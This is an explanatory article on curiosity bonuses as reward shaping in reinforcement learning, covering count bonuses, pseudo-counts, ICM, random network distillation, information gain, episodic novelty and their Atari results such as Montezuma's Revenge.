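# Curiosity bonuses as reward shaping, and how they differ from generating a reward function

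## What is reward shaping, and is a curiosity bonus a kind of it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Reward shaping means adding an extra reward to the one that scores the task, usually so that the agent learns faster. A curiosity bonus is a reward for reaching situations that are new to the agent or that it predicted badly, and the agent computes it from its own experience. Researchers mostly use these bonuses when the task's own reward is too rare to learn from.

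Whether a curiosity bonus is a kind of reward shaping depends partly on how the term is defined, and researchers answer differently. The answer matters because the theory of reward shaping includes guarantees about what an agent will end up doing, and the older guarantees assume a simpler kind of added reward than a curiosity bonus.

### The parts of the problem

In a simple example, an agent moves around a small grid of squares with a wall across the middle. The agent and a key start on the same side, and the only way through the wall is a locked door. The agent can step in four directions, pick up the key and try the door. It receives a reward of 1 when the door opens and 0 at every other step.

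The state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. In the grid, it consists of the agent's square, whether the agent holds the key, and whether the door is open. At each step the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. An episode is one attempt, which in the grid ends when the door opens or after, say, 100 steps. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each state, it gives either a single action or a probability for each possible action.

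The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its rewards over time. Most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, opening the door on the 21st step adds about 0.82 to the return, and opening it on the 51st step adds about 0.61, so the agent gets a higher return by opening the door sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. In the grid, that policy takes the shortest route to the key and from there to the door.

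The agent begins without knowing any of this and has to find out by acting. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) illustrates the dilemma with a gambler facing a row of slot machines whose odds are unknown. If the gambler tries every machine equally often (exploration), he wastes plays on bad machines, but if he settles early on whichever machine has paid best so far (exploitation), he may settle on the wrong one.

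*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) uses Sebastian Thrun's 1992 distinction between undirected and directed exploration. In undirected exploration, the agent picks actions at random, while in directed exploration it uses the information it has already gathered to seek out places it has seldom visited or could learn more from. A curiosity bonus directs exploration by rewarding the agent for visiting such places.

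### Why a rare reward defeats random search

A simple learner acts more or less at random at first, then becomes more likely to repeat whatever actions earned a reward. In the key-and-door grid, the agent earns no reward until it opens the door, so it has no rewarded actions to repeat until it does that by accident. An episode in which it carries the key to within a square of the door scores 0, the same as one in which it walks into a wall a hundred times.

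How long a random agent takes to reach the reward by accident depends on how many actions it has to get right. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) considers a task that requires a precise sequence of N actions before the first reward. If random play gets each action right with some fixed probability, the expected wait grows exponentially with N. The paper's toy example is the blind cliff walk, a row of N states with two actions, one of which leads to the next state while the other sends the agent over the edge and back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. A random agent needs on the order of 2^N steps to get there once, which is about a thousand for ten states and about a million for twenty. The grid has a milder form of the same problem, since a wrong step there wastes time but doesn't send the agent back to the start.

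The best-known real case is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player moves through a series of rooms, collecting keys, diamonds and other items while avoiding opponents and traps. Its reward is sparse, meaning it is zero at almost every step. The first reward comes from collecting a key in the first room. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb up a third ladder. The chance of doing all this by accident is the product of the chances of each part, and Salimans and Chen report that uniformly random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

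Salimans and Chen's own experiment is good evidence that the search is the main obstacle. They recorded one playthrough of the game and started training episodes from states near its end, so that the next reward was always close. Each time the agent matched the recorded score from there, they moved the starting point back toward the beginning. On the blind cliff walk, this turned exponential growth into quadratic growth. On Montezuma's Revenge, an off-the-shelf learning algorithm with no curiosity bonus reached 74,500 points, against 71,500 for the demonstration. The method requires a demonstration and a game that can restart from any point. The skill was also somewhat brittle, as the average score fell to 10,000 when they made the game repeat the agent's last action a quarter of the time.

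Much of the evidence on curiosity bonuses consists of scores on this game. As of 2018, two agents with count bonuses (which are smaller for a state the more often the agent has visited it) had reached about 3,700 and 6,600 points. Expert human players reported scores more than ten times as high as the 71,500-point demonstration. Comparisons between agents are rough because the game is deterministic and each research team adds its own amount of randomness. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) still chose the game for their tests because they think an agent will not consistently find its task rewards unless it also trains on a bonus.

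### Adding a second reward

Where there is no demonstration to start from, the designer can give the agent something else to learn from in the meantime. The common form is a sum:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

Here β is a weight that the designer chooses. The agent trains on the total, but only the task reward measures its performance. If opening the door earns a reward of 1 and each new square earns a bonus of 1, then at β = 0.01 a hundred new squares add as much to the total as opening the door.

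In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) describe one remedy for a bonus that misleads the agent, which is to lower the bonus's weight until the problem stops. They object that this may also make the bonus less effective, and that in general it guarantees nothing about the agent's final behaviour. Their tests included DoorKey, a grid world much like the example above.

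The added term can encode a lot of knowledge about the task or none. For example, a designer might reward the agent for getting closer to the key and, once it has the key, for getting closer to the door. To write that reward, the designer must know where both things are and that the key comes first. It is also easy to get wrong. If the key is at the other end of the room, rewarding only closeness to the door may draw the agent away from the key and towards a door it cannot open.

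Now suppose the designer rewards the agent for each square it visits for the first time. This requires only a list of visited squares, and the same few lines of code would work in a maze or in a grid with no door. The drawback is that the agent gets the same bonus for reaching an empty corner as for reaching the square with the key.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) draw much the same contrast in *BAMDP Shaping* with two pictures of a grid. One shows a reward based on closeness to the goal, which depends only on where the agent is. The other shows a reward based on how many distinct states the agent has visited so far. That number rises only when the agent reaches a new state, so as training goes on the agent has to travel further from its starting point to earn any reward.

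A classical shaping term is a function F(s, a, s′) of a single step, which consists of a state, an action, and the next state. A curiosity bonus is a function F(h) of the whole history h, so the same step can earn a large bonus early in training and none later. Standard theory defines a task by a reward that depends on the current step. Lidayan and colleagues note that a task reward plus a history-dependent bonus does not, in general, qualify as a reward function in that theory.

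They also give an account of why both kinds of term can help. Write V(s, h) for the return that an ideal learner can expect from state s after observing history h, and h₀ for its history at the outset, before it has learned anything. Then

V(s, h) = V(s, h₀) + [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)]

The equation is true by definition, but it is useful because it separates two kinds of value. V(s, h₀) is the value of opportunity, which is what the position is worth given the learner's initial beliefs. The bracketed term is the value of information, which is what the learner's observations since then have added. A reward for closeness to the goal compensates for a learner that initially underestimates the value of states near the goal. A novelty bonus rewards gathering information, which can be valuable even when the search finds nothing. A learner that searches an empty wing of a maze finds no reward there,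 but it has less of the maze left to search. In the key-and-door grid, a reward for approaching the key substitutes for knowledge the agent lacks, while a bonus for new squares encourages the agent to gather that knowledge.

### Two histories

Reward shaping and curiosity bonuses developed separately. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) traces shaping from B. F. Skinner's work on operant conditioning in the 1930s to Dorigo and Colombetti's work on training physical robots in the 1990s. The field's standard cautionary example comes from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm were teaching an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly without reaching the goal. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a theorem on which added rewards leave the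 optimal policies unchanged, and most later work on shaping starts from it.

The idea behind curiosity bonuses came from psychology. Since the 1950s, psychologists had been trying to explain why animals and people explore without external reward, and they came to call this intrinsic motivation. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed artificial curiosity for learning machines in 1991. Barto, Singh and Chentanez brought the psychologists' term into reinforcement learning in 2004 and 2005. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) credits them with introducing intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning, with prediction error as the reward, but still reviews reward shaping and intrinsic motivation as separate literatures.

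By 2016, researchers were adding count bonuses to Atari game scores. An agent with such a bonus looks formally the same as one with a shaping reward, because both train on the task reward plus an extra term.

### The dispute over terms

Forbes and colleagues (2025) call intrinsic motivation "a subfield of reward shaping". They distinguish it by its generality, because most such bonuses are not specific to a task, and by its complexity, because the bonuses often depend on the agent's entire training history and on extra neural networks. Classifying it this way is useful in practice because any term that a designer adds to the task reward can change which policy is optimal, whatever the term's source. A curiosity bonus therefore needs the same scrutiny as a reward for progress on a bicycle.

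Bahrpeyma is more reluctant to count novelty bonuses as shaping. That review covers dynamic reward shaping, an added reward whose rule changes after learning has begun. Novelty bonuses meet this definition because visit counts and prediction networks change as experience accumulates, and the review includes them under what it calls a broad convention. It also notes that their inventors may not have meant them as shaping, and that a reader who reserves the term for a deliberately revised shaping rule may prefer to classify them differently.

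Lidayan and colleagues call both intrinsic motivation and reward shaping pseudo-rewards. They usually use "intrinsic motivation" for pseudo-rewards that contain less knowledge of the task and "reward shaping" for those that contain more, so the two differ in degree. They then treat every pseudo-reward as shaping in a larger problem whose states include everything the agent has observed.

Terminology also varies between papers. Amin and colleagues use "intrinsically-motivated exploration" only for methods that explore without regard to the task reward, and they put bonuses that supplement a task reward in a different category. By their usage, a count bonus added to a game score is not intrinsic motivation.

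Here, reward shaping means adding any further reward to an existing task reward to make learning faster, so a curiosity bonus counts as shaping whenever a designer adds it to a task reward. Curiosity bonuses are usually used this way, and adding the two rewards raises the question of whether the agent will end up pursuing the task or the bonus. Narrower definitions of shaping are also reasonable, since the 1999 theorem concerns added rewards that depend on a single step and follow a fixed rule, and calling a curiosity bonus "shaping" does not make the theorem apply to it. Some researchers train agents on curiosity alone, as Forbes and colleagues noted in 2024, and that is not shaping because there is no task reward to shape.

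Reward shaping adds to an existing task reward, whereas reward generation creates a task reward when there is none usable for training. For example, a language model can write one as code from a description of the task.

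## How is novelty turned into a reward?

A curiosity bonus is a number that the agent can compute as it acts and that usually shrinks as a situation becomes familiar. The simplest method counts visits to each state. Counting stops working when the agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice, as in a video game where each state is a screen of pixels. Most later methods therefore train a model on the agent's experience and derive the bonus from the model's errors, from how much a new observation changes the model, or from differences between several models.

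### Count bonuses

The agent can keep a table with one entry per state and add 1 to the entry at each visit. If N is the number of visits so far, the usual count bonus is

bonus = 1/√N

Before weighting by β, the bonus is 0.5 for a state the agent has seen 4 times and 0.1 for one it has seen 100 times.

The size of the bonus depends on what the table counts. In the key-and-door grid, picking up the key changes the state, so every square gets a new entry with no visits. The agent then receives a large bonus for going round the room again, and this time it can open the door. If the table recorded only squares, the agent would receive very little bonus for the second trip.

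The square root comes from statistics. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, start from a gambler choosing among slot machines. The gambler adds a margin of error to each machine's average payout so far and plays the machine with the highest total. The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the machine has been played. Suppose one machine has paid 0.5 on average over 100 plays and another has paid 0.3 over 4 plays. With a margin of exactly 1/√N, the totals are 0.6 and 0.8, so the gambler plays the less familiar machine. If it keeps averaging 0.3, its total drops below 0.6 once it has been played 12 times, and the gambler switches back. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty, because the gambler assumes an unfamiliar machine may be better than its average so far and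 plays it to find out.

Strehl and Littman's algorithm MBIE-EB (Model-Based Interval Estimation with Exploration Bonus) applies the same idea to tasks with many states. For each state s and action a, the agent records the number of times N(s,a) it has taken that action there, the average reward R̂(s,a), and how often each next state followed. It then solves for the values V that satisfy

V(s) = max over a of [ R̂(s,a) + β/√N(s,a) + γ × average V(s′) ]

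where the average runs over the next states s′ in the proportions observed so far. The agent takes the action with the highest bracket, records the result and solves again. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which builds a newer algorithm on MBIE-EB, describes this as planning in an optimistic version of the task. Because V(s′) includes the bonuses that lie beyond s′, the agent will cross several familiar squares to get to an unfamiliar corner.

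Strehl and Littman proved that, with high probability, MBIE-EB acts close to optimally on all but a limited number of steps. Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018), in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, give the limit, ignoring logarithmic factors, as

|S|² |A| / (ε³ (1−γ)⁶)

Here |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and ε is how far the agent's expected return may fall below the best possible before a step counts as a mistake. The guarantee limits how many mistakes the agent makes but not when they happen, because the agent may take a very long time to reach some part of its environment and must still be allowed to make mistakes there.

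The guarantee is more useful for justifying the form of the bonus than for predicting how an agent will perform. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1−γ)⁶ alone is 10¹². At that discount factor, the proof also requires a β of more than 100 for rewards between 0 and 1. Strehl and Littman used β values from 0.01 to 0.05 in their experiments, as did the researchers who later brought count bonuses to Atari games, so the guarantee doesn't cover agents in practice.

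Some designers use 1/N instead of 1/√N, which gives a bonus of only 0.01 after 100 visits. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2009 result by Kolter and Ng that a bonus shrinking this fast cannot support a guarantee like MBIE-EB's. The bonus can fade before the agent has enough data to know which action is better.

### Pseudo-counts

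On a game screen, even an enemy moving by one pixel produces a new state, so nearly every visit count is 0 or 1. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that all unvisited states get the same bonus, so the bonus cannot steer the agent towards the more unusual of two new screens.

One remedy is to group similar states and count visits to each group. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a version that converts each state into a short hash code and counts how often each code occurs. According to Ali Taïga and colleagues, grouping lets the agent explore faster because the limit on mistakes then depends on the number of groups. However, the agent may settle for a worse policy, since states in the same group may require different actions.

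Bellemare and colleagues avoid explicit groups by using a density model, which learns from the states the agent has visited and assigns a probability to any state. Let ρ be the probability of the current state before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model were a plain table with N visits to this state out of n visits in total, then

ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

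Bellemare and colleagues keep these two equations for any density model and treat N and n as unknowns. Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose one more sighting of a state raises the model's probability for it from 0.010 to 0.012. The pseudo-count is 0.010 × 0.988 / 0.002 = 4.94, or about 5, and the bonus 1/√N̂ is about 0.45. If the probability had risen only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count would be about 99 and the bonus about 0.1. A small rise means the model had little left to learn about the state. A screen the agent has never seen can have a pseudo-count above zero if the model has trained on similar ones.

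Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between waiting and walking upwards, for 250,000 frames each. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero at the first crossing, grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, and stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. The agent actually visited the top 1,285 times and the start about 140,000 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these totals and did not preserve the ratio between them, so they are better used as a rough measure of familiarity than as a count of visits.

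The main Atari experiments in "Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" used the bonus 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the state's pseudo-count, an estimate of how often it has been visited. The added 0.01 prevents division by zero when a state is completely new and caps the bonus at 0.5.

The density model is the weak point. If its pseudo-counts rise too quickly, the bonus fades early and exploration can fail altogether. If they rise too slowly, the agent wastes time on familiar states. In the analysis by Ali Taïga and colleagues (2018), a bonus twice as large as necessary quadruples the limit on mistakes, a milder problem than missing part of the environment. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the original simple pixel model with a neural network, but such models add a good deal of computation. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic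 motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, describes pseudo-counts as hard to approximate in practice because they need a powerful density model that updates continually as the agent acts.

### Prediction error and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module

A prediction-error bonus measures novelty without estimating a probability for each state. The agent trains a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and receives a larger bonus when the prediction is worse. Prediction error can indicate novelty because a model usually predicts familiar situations better than unfamiliar ones.

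Stadie, Levine and Abbeel tried this on Atari games in *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models* (2015). A model that predicted raw pixels gave nearly the same bonus at most steps. They got more useful bonuses by first training an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and having the forward model predict that network's internal encoding. They divided the squared error by the largest error so far and by a term that grew with time, so the bonus declined even where the predictions did not improve.

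In the reported Bowling example, the agent without the bonus settled into knocking down six pins per frame in the same way. With the bonus, the forward model soon learned to predict that outcome, so the bonus for repeating it shrank and the agent tried releasing the ball from other points.

An autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole image, including parts that have nothing to do with the agent. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that tries to predict every leaf will keep making errors, so it will stay curious about the leaves even though they make no difference to it. The researchers wanted features that cover only what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a vehicle with another driver.

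Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) has three parts:

- An encoder turns each observation s into a list of numbers φ(s), its features. In their experiments, it reduced four small greyscale frames to 288 features.
- An inverse model receives φ(s) and φ(s′), the features before and after an action, and predicts which action the agent took. Training on this task shapes the encoder. The leaves do not help to identify the action, so the encoder has no incentive to represent them.
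- A forward model receives φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′).

The bonus is the squared error of the forward model,

bonus = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction, η sets the scale, and the double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. With only two features, a prediction of (0.2, 0.5) and an actual result of (0.8, 0.1), the squared distance is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. At η = 1 the bonus is 0.26. In the key-and-door grid, the forward model may at first predict that a door stays shut when the agent tries it with the key. The first opening would then earn a large bonus, and later openings would earn less as the model learns.

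All the parts train while the agent acts. The inverse model also keeps the encoder from assigning the same features to every observation. An encoder trained only on the forward error could do this because identical features are trivial to predict. But they would contain no information about the action, so the inverse model would do badly.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the model has to predict. In random network distillation (RND), the model looks at the current observation and tries to reproduce the output of a second neural network whose weights are random and never change. The output has no meaning, but it is always the same for the same observation. The procedure is as follows:

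1. The designer creates a target network f with fixed random weights and a predictor network f̂ with trainable weights. Both turn an observation into a list of numbers.
2. After each action, the agent passes the new observation s′ through both networks and receives the bonus ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².
3. After collecting a batch of experience, the agent updates its policy using both the task reward and the bonus.
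4. The predictor trains on observations from the batch to bring its output closer to the target's.

The predictor's error falls on observations like those it has trained on and stays high on unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with one other digit, changing the proportions while keeping the total number of images fixed. The more examples of the other digit they included, the lower the error on new images of that digit.

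The bonus measures novelty only as long as the predictor does worse on unfamiliar inputs. A perfect training method could find a predictor that matches the target on every possible input, including unseen ones, and then nothing would earn a bonus. In the experiment, ordinary training did not generalise that far.

The fixed target removes two unwanted causes of prediction error. A forward model may fail because the next state is random or because its inputs lack the information it needs. RND's target depends only on the current observation, and the designer can give the predictor the same kind of network as the target, so an exact match is possible. This protects RND from a common form of the noisy-TV problem, in which a curious agent keeps returning to randomness it can never learn to predict.

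RND also needs its inputs and rewards to be on a suitable scale. The target cannot adapt to its inputs, so if these vary too little, its outputs will be almost the same for every observation. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract a running average from each input, divide by its running standard deviation (its typical spread), and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They get initial values for these statistics by letting a random agent play briefly beforehand. The size of the bonus also differs greatly between games and stages of training, so they keep it comparable by dividing it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns.

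How fast the bonus fades is partly a design choice. Burda and colleagues ran many copies of a game at once to collect more experience for the policy. Training the predictor on all of that experience would have made the bonus disappear sooner, so with 128 copies they trained it on only a quarter of the data.

### Separate returns for the task and the bonus

Burda and colleagues also changed how the agent adds up its rewards. An agent usually stops counting rewards when an episode ends, but they let the return continue into the next episode. Suppose a difficult jump might lead to an unseen room but will probably end the game. If bonuses after a game over don't count, the agent has a strong reason to avoid the jump. With the continuing return, an agent that fails the jump loses only the time it takes to get back, and it can still expect to find new rooms later.

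Burda and colleagues let the bonus return run across episodes but end the task return at each game over, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, deliberately lose, and collect it again in the next game.

To learn from both, the agent needs separate forecasts. Many learning algorithms train a value function, which estimates the return from each state. Burda and colleagues gave theirs two outputs, or heads, one for the task return and one for the bonus return, and added them:

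V = V_task + V_bonus

Separate heads work because the total return is the sum of the task return and the bonus return. They also allow separate discount factors. The defaults were 0.999 for the task and 0.99 for the bonus, so the agent gives more weight to distant task rewards than to distant novelty bonuses.

In tests with no task reward, agents found more rooms in Montezuma's Revenge when the bonus return continued across episodes than when it ended with each episode. With a task reward added, they again found more rooms, but their average scores were about the same. When both returns ended with the episode, two heads did no better than one, though Burda and colleagues had expected them to. The second head is therefore useful mainly because it lets the two returns follow different rules.

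These details matter when comparing results, because researchers use the name RND for both the bonus and the whole training method. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) implemented only the bonus formula. They note that the original agent's additional techniques were critical to its final performance.

### Information gain and disagreement

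A large error does not always mean that there is something to learn. A fair coin remains unpredictable after a thousand tosses, although further tosses teach the agent almost nothing. An information-gain bonus rewards the agent for the change in what its model has learned:

bonus = KL(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.5 to a door being locked and 0.5 to it being only stuck. After one push, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1. The gain is the divergence of the new probabilities from the old, which is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. An observation that doesn't change the probabilities gives no reward.

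VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration), which Houthooft and colleagues introduced in 2016, computes its bonus from a neural network that predicts the next state. Each weight in the network is a probability distribution with a mean and a spread, instead of a single number. After each transition, VIME calculates how much the new data would shift these distributions and uses the size of the shift as the bonus. The exact calculation is infeasible for a large network, so VIME uses an approximation, which still adds computation for every transition.

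Bellemare and colleagues connected information gain to counting. For a density model that averages over many candidate models, they proved that

information gain ≤ ln(ρ′/ρ) ≤ 1/N̂

provided that training on a state never lowers its probability in any of the candidate models. In the earlier example, ln(0.012/0.010) is about 0.18 and 1/N̂ is about 0.20, while the pseudo-count bonus 1/√N̂ is 0.45. The information gain is therefore no larger than 1/N̂, and Kolter and Ng's result implies that a bonus this small cannot guarantee near-optimal exploration in the worst case. The inequality concerns models of which states occur, so it does not apply directly to VIME, which models what follows each action.

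Disagreement is a cheaper way to estimate what the agent has yet to learn. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta trained several forward models with different starting weights. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

bonus = average over models of ‖prediction − mean prediction‖²

If three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for some feature, the variance is 0.06. After more training they might predict 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and the bonus would be close to zero. With a coin toss coded as 0 or 1, each model ideally learns to predict the average, 0.5, so their disagreement disappears even though their errors stay large. The agent can also compute this bonus for an action it has not taken, because the formula does not use the actual next state.

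Burda and colleagues link RND to this approach by showing that, under certain assumptions, RND's error estimates the variance that a collection of models would have. RND gets this estimate from a single predictor and a fixed target, which is partly why it takes so little compute.

### Novelty within an episode

The bonuses described so far are lifelong bonuses, which measure novelty against all of the agent's past experience. As Yuan notes, both count and prediction-error bonuses vanish over time and stop encouraging exploration. This is particularly a problem when every episode has a new layout. After thousands of mazes, every corridor looks familiar, but the agent still has to search the current maze.

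An episodic bonus measures novelty only against the current episode and resets when the next one begins. Whether the bonus return continues after a game over is a separate choice. RND measures novelty over the agent's lifetime and carries the return across episodes, but a designer could combine either kind of novelty with either kind of return.

Never Give Up, an agent that Badia and colleagues introduced in 2020, multiplies an episodic bonus by a lifelong term:

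bonus = episodic novelty × min(max(α, 1), 5)

For the episodic part, the agent trains an encoder with an inverse model, as in ICM, and stores the encoded features of every observation in the current episode. It compares each new observation with its nearest neighbours in this memory, and many close neighbours mean low novelty. The episodic reward behaves roughly like 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state within the episode. The lifelong part α comes from RND's error. It equals 1 when the error is average and rises by 1 for each standard deviation above average.

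The limits on α keep the multiplier between 1 and 5. If the episodic novelty is 0.5 and α is 3, the bonus is 1.5. Once the observation is familiar over the agent's lifetime, α drops to 1 or below, the multiplier stays at 1, and the bonus is 0.5. Lifetime familiarity alone never reduces the bonus to zero, so the agent keeps exploring in every episode.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, compare two other bonuses that reset with each episode. One is E3B, which Henaff and colleagues introduced in 2022:

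bonus = φ(o)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(o)

Here φ(o) lists the features of the current observation, again from an encoder trained with an inverse model. The matrix C summarises the features seen earlier in the episode, with a small constant λ added along its diagonal so that it can always be inverted. The bonus is large when the current features point in a direction that the episode has rarely covered. In the simplest case, each square of a grid has its own feature, which is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. The formula then reduces to 1/(n + λ), where n is the number of earlier visits to the square in this episode. With λ = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.25 on the fourth. E3B thus extends episodic counts to observations that the agent cannot count directly.

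The other is NovelD, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021. It rewards a step from a familiar observation o to a less familiar one o′:

bonus = max(w(o′) − α·w(o), 0), only on the first visit to o′ in the episode

In this formula, w is the RND error and α is a weight the designer chooses. If w is 0.2 in the current room and 0.8 in the next, then at α = 0.5 the step into the next room gives a bonus of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Stepping back gives no bonus, because 0.2 − 0.4 is negative and the agent has already visited the first room. This concentrates the bonus at the edge of the territory the agent knows, whereas E3B gives a graded bonus at every step.

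In the version that Malegaonkar and colleagues tested, both bonuses depend only on the current observation, not on the agent's memory of what led up to it. Two situations that look identical therefore count as the same, even if the agent has learned something important in between.

| Bonus | What it measures | Main cost | When it fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count (including MBIE-EB) | Visits to a state, or to a state and action | A table entry for each; MBIE-EB also has to solve a model of the task | As 1/√N |
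| Pseudo-count | How much one more sighting raises a state's probability | A density model that trains continually | As the model becomes familiar with similar states |
| ICM | Error in predicting the features of the next observation | An encoder, an inverse model and a forward model | As predictions improve; it may never fade where outcomes are random |
| RND | Error in copying a fixed random network | One trained network and one fixed network | As the predictor trains on similar observations |
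| Information gain (VIME) | How much an observation changes the model | Approximate probability distributions over the model's weights | When new data no longer change the model |
| Disagreement | Variance between the predictions of several models | Several forward models | When the models agree, even if outcomes remain random |
| Never Give Up | Novelty in the episode, multiplied by lifelong novelty | An episodic memory, an encoder and RND | With repeated visits in an episode; the episodic part resets |
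| E3B | How unusual the current features are for the episode | An encoder and a matrix inverse | As the episode covers similar features; resets each episode |
| NovelD | Increase in RND error from one observation to the next | RND and a record of visits in the episode | After the first visit in an episode, and over training as RND error falls |

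## How much do curiosity bonuses help an agent find rewards?

In a few games, adding a curiosity bonus raises an agent's score from zero to above that of an average human player. But when researchers add bonuses to a strong learning algorithm and test it on many games, large gains are rare and some scores fall. Results from different papers are hard to compare because researchers often introduce a new bonus along with a better learning algorithm, more training or both.

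### Random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge

Burda and colleagues tested their RND bonus on six Atari games with sparse rewards. The bonus is the agent's error in predicting the output of a fixed random network. The agent learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. In most experiments it played 128 copies of a game at once for a total of 1.97 billion frames, equivalent to about a year of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

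For comparison, they trained PPO with no bonus and PPO with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation. These are the average scores at the end of training, next to the best earlier results and an average human player:

| Game | PPO alone | PPO with RND | PPO with forward-model bonus | Best earlier result | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
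| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,813 | 1,188 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, RND more than tripled PPO's score. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally finished the level. RND also made a large difference in Private Eye and Venture, although its Private Eye score was well below the earlier record. It made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris, and in Pitfall! the agent found no positive reward with or without it.

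Agents can reliably average about 2,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge without any special exploration method, so only the points above that can be credited to the bonus. Training with the bonus on eight times as much data, about 16 billion frames from 1,024 copies of the game, raised the average by roughly a quarter, to 10,070.

Scores also varied widely between runs. When Burda and colleagues repeated one setting with ten random seeds instead of five, they got a very different average. They suspect that a few early choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room, largely determine the score.

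The agent rarely finished the game's first level, which requires entering a room behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens any one door and then disappears. The agent must therefore leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points at once. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, so the agent found the solution only by accident. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND can handle local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not plans that coordinate decisions over a long time.

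### Curiosity without a task reward

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the RND bonus alone, without the task reward. These agents consistently found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21. In the most successful setting, four of the five runs reached a best score of 6,700. The agents scored because some actions that earn points, such as picking up a key, also open the way to new rooms. Once those actions became repetitive, the agents had no incentive to keep doing them, and their scores did not stay high.

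In a companion project, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested curiosity alone on a much wider range of tasks. They used 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two 3D mazes. The bonus was a forward model's prediction error, as in ICM. They also hid the end of each episode from the agent, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent that receives 1 point for every step it stays alive will learn to score well.

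The curious agent outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games when it used features from an inverse model, and in 70% when it used features from a fixed random network. A random player is easy to beat, but in some games the curious agent scored comparably to agents trained on the game's own points. In Super Mario Bros., an agent playing 2,048 copies at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged robot developed a motion like walking, and an agent with a paddle learned to keep two balls in the air.

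Burda and colleagues suggest that game design explains part of this success. Designers guide players through a game by showing them new things as they progress, so players tend to earn points as they reach something new. In Breakout, each brick that disappears earns points and leaves a less familiar pattern. Losing the last life restores the original wall of bricks, which the agent has seen many times, so a curious agent tries to stay alive.

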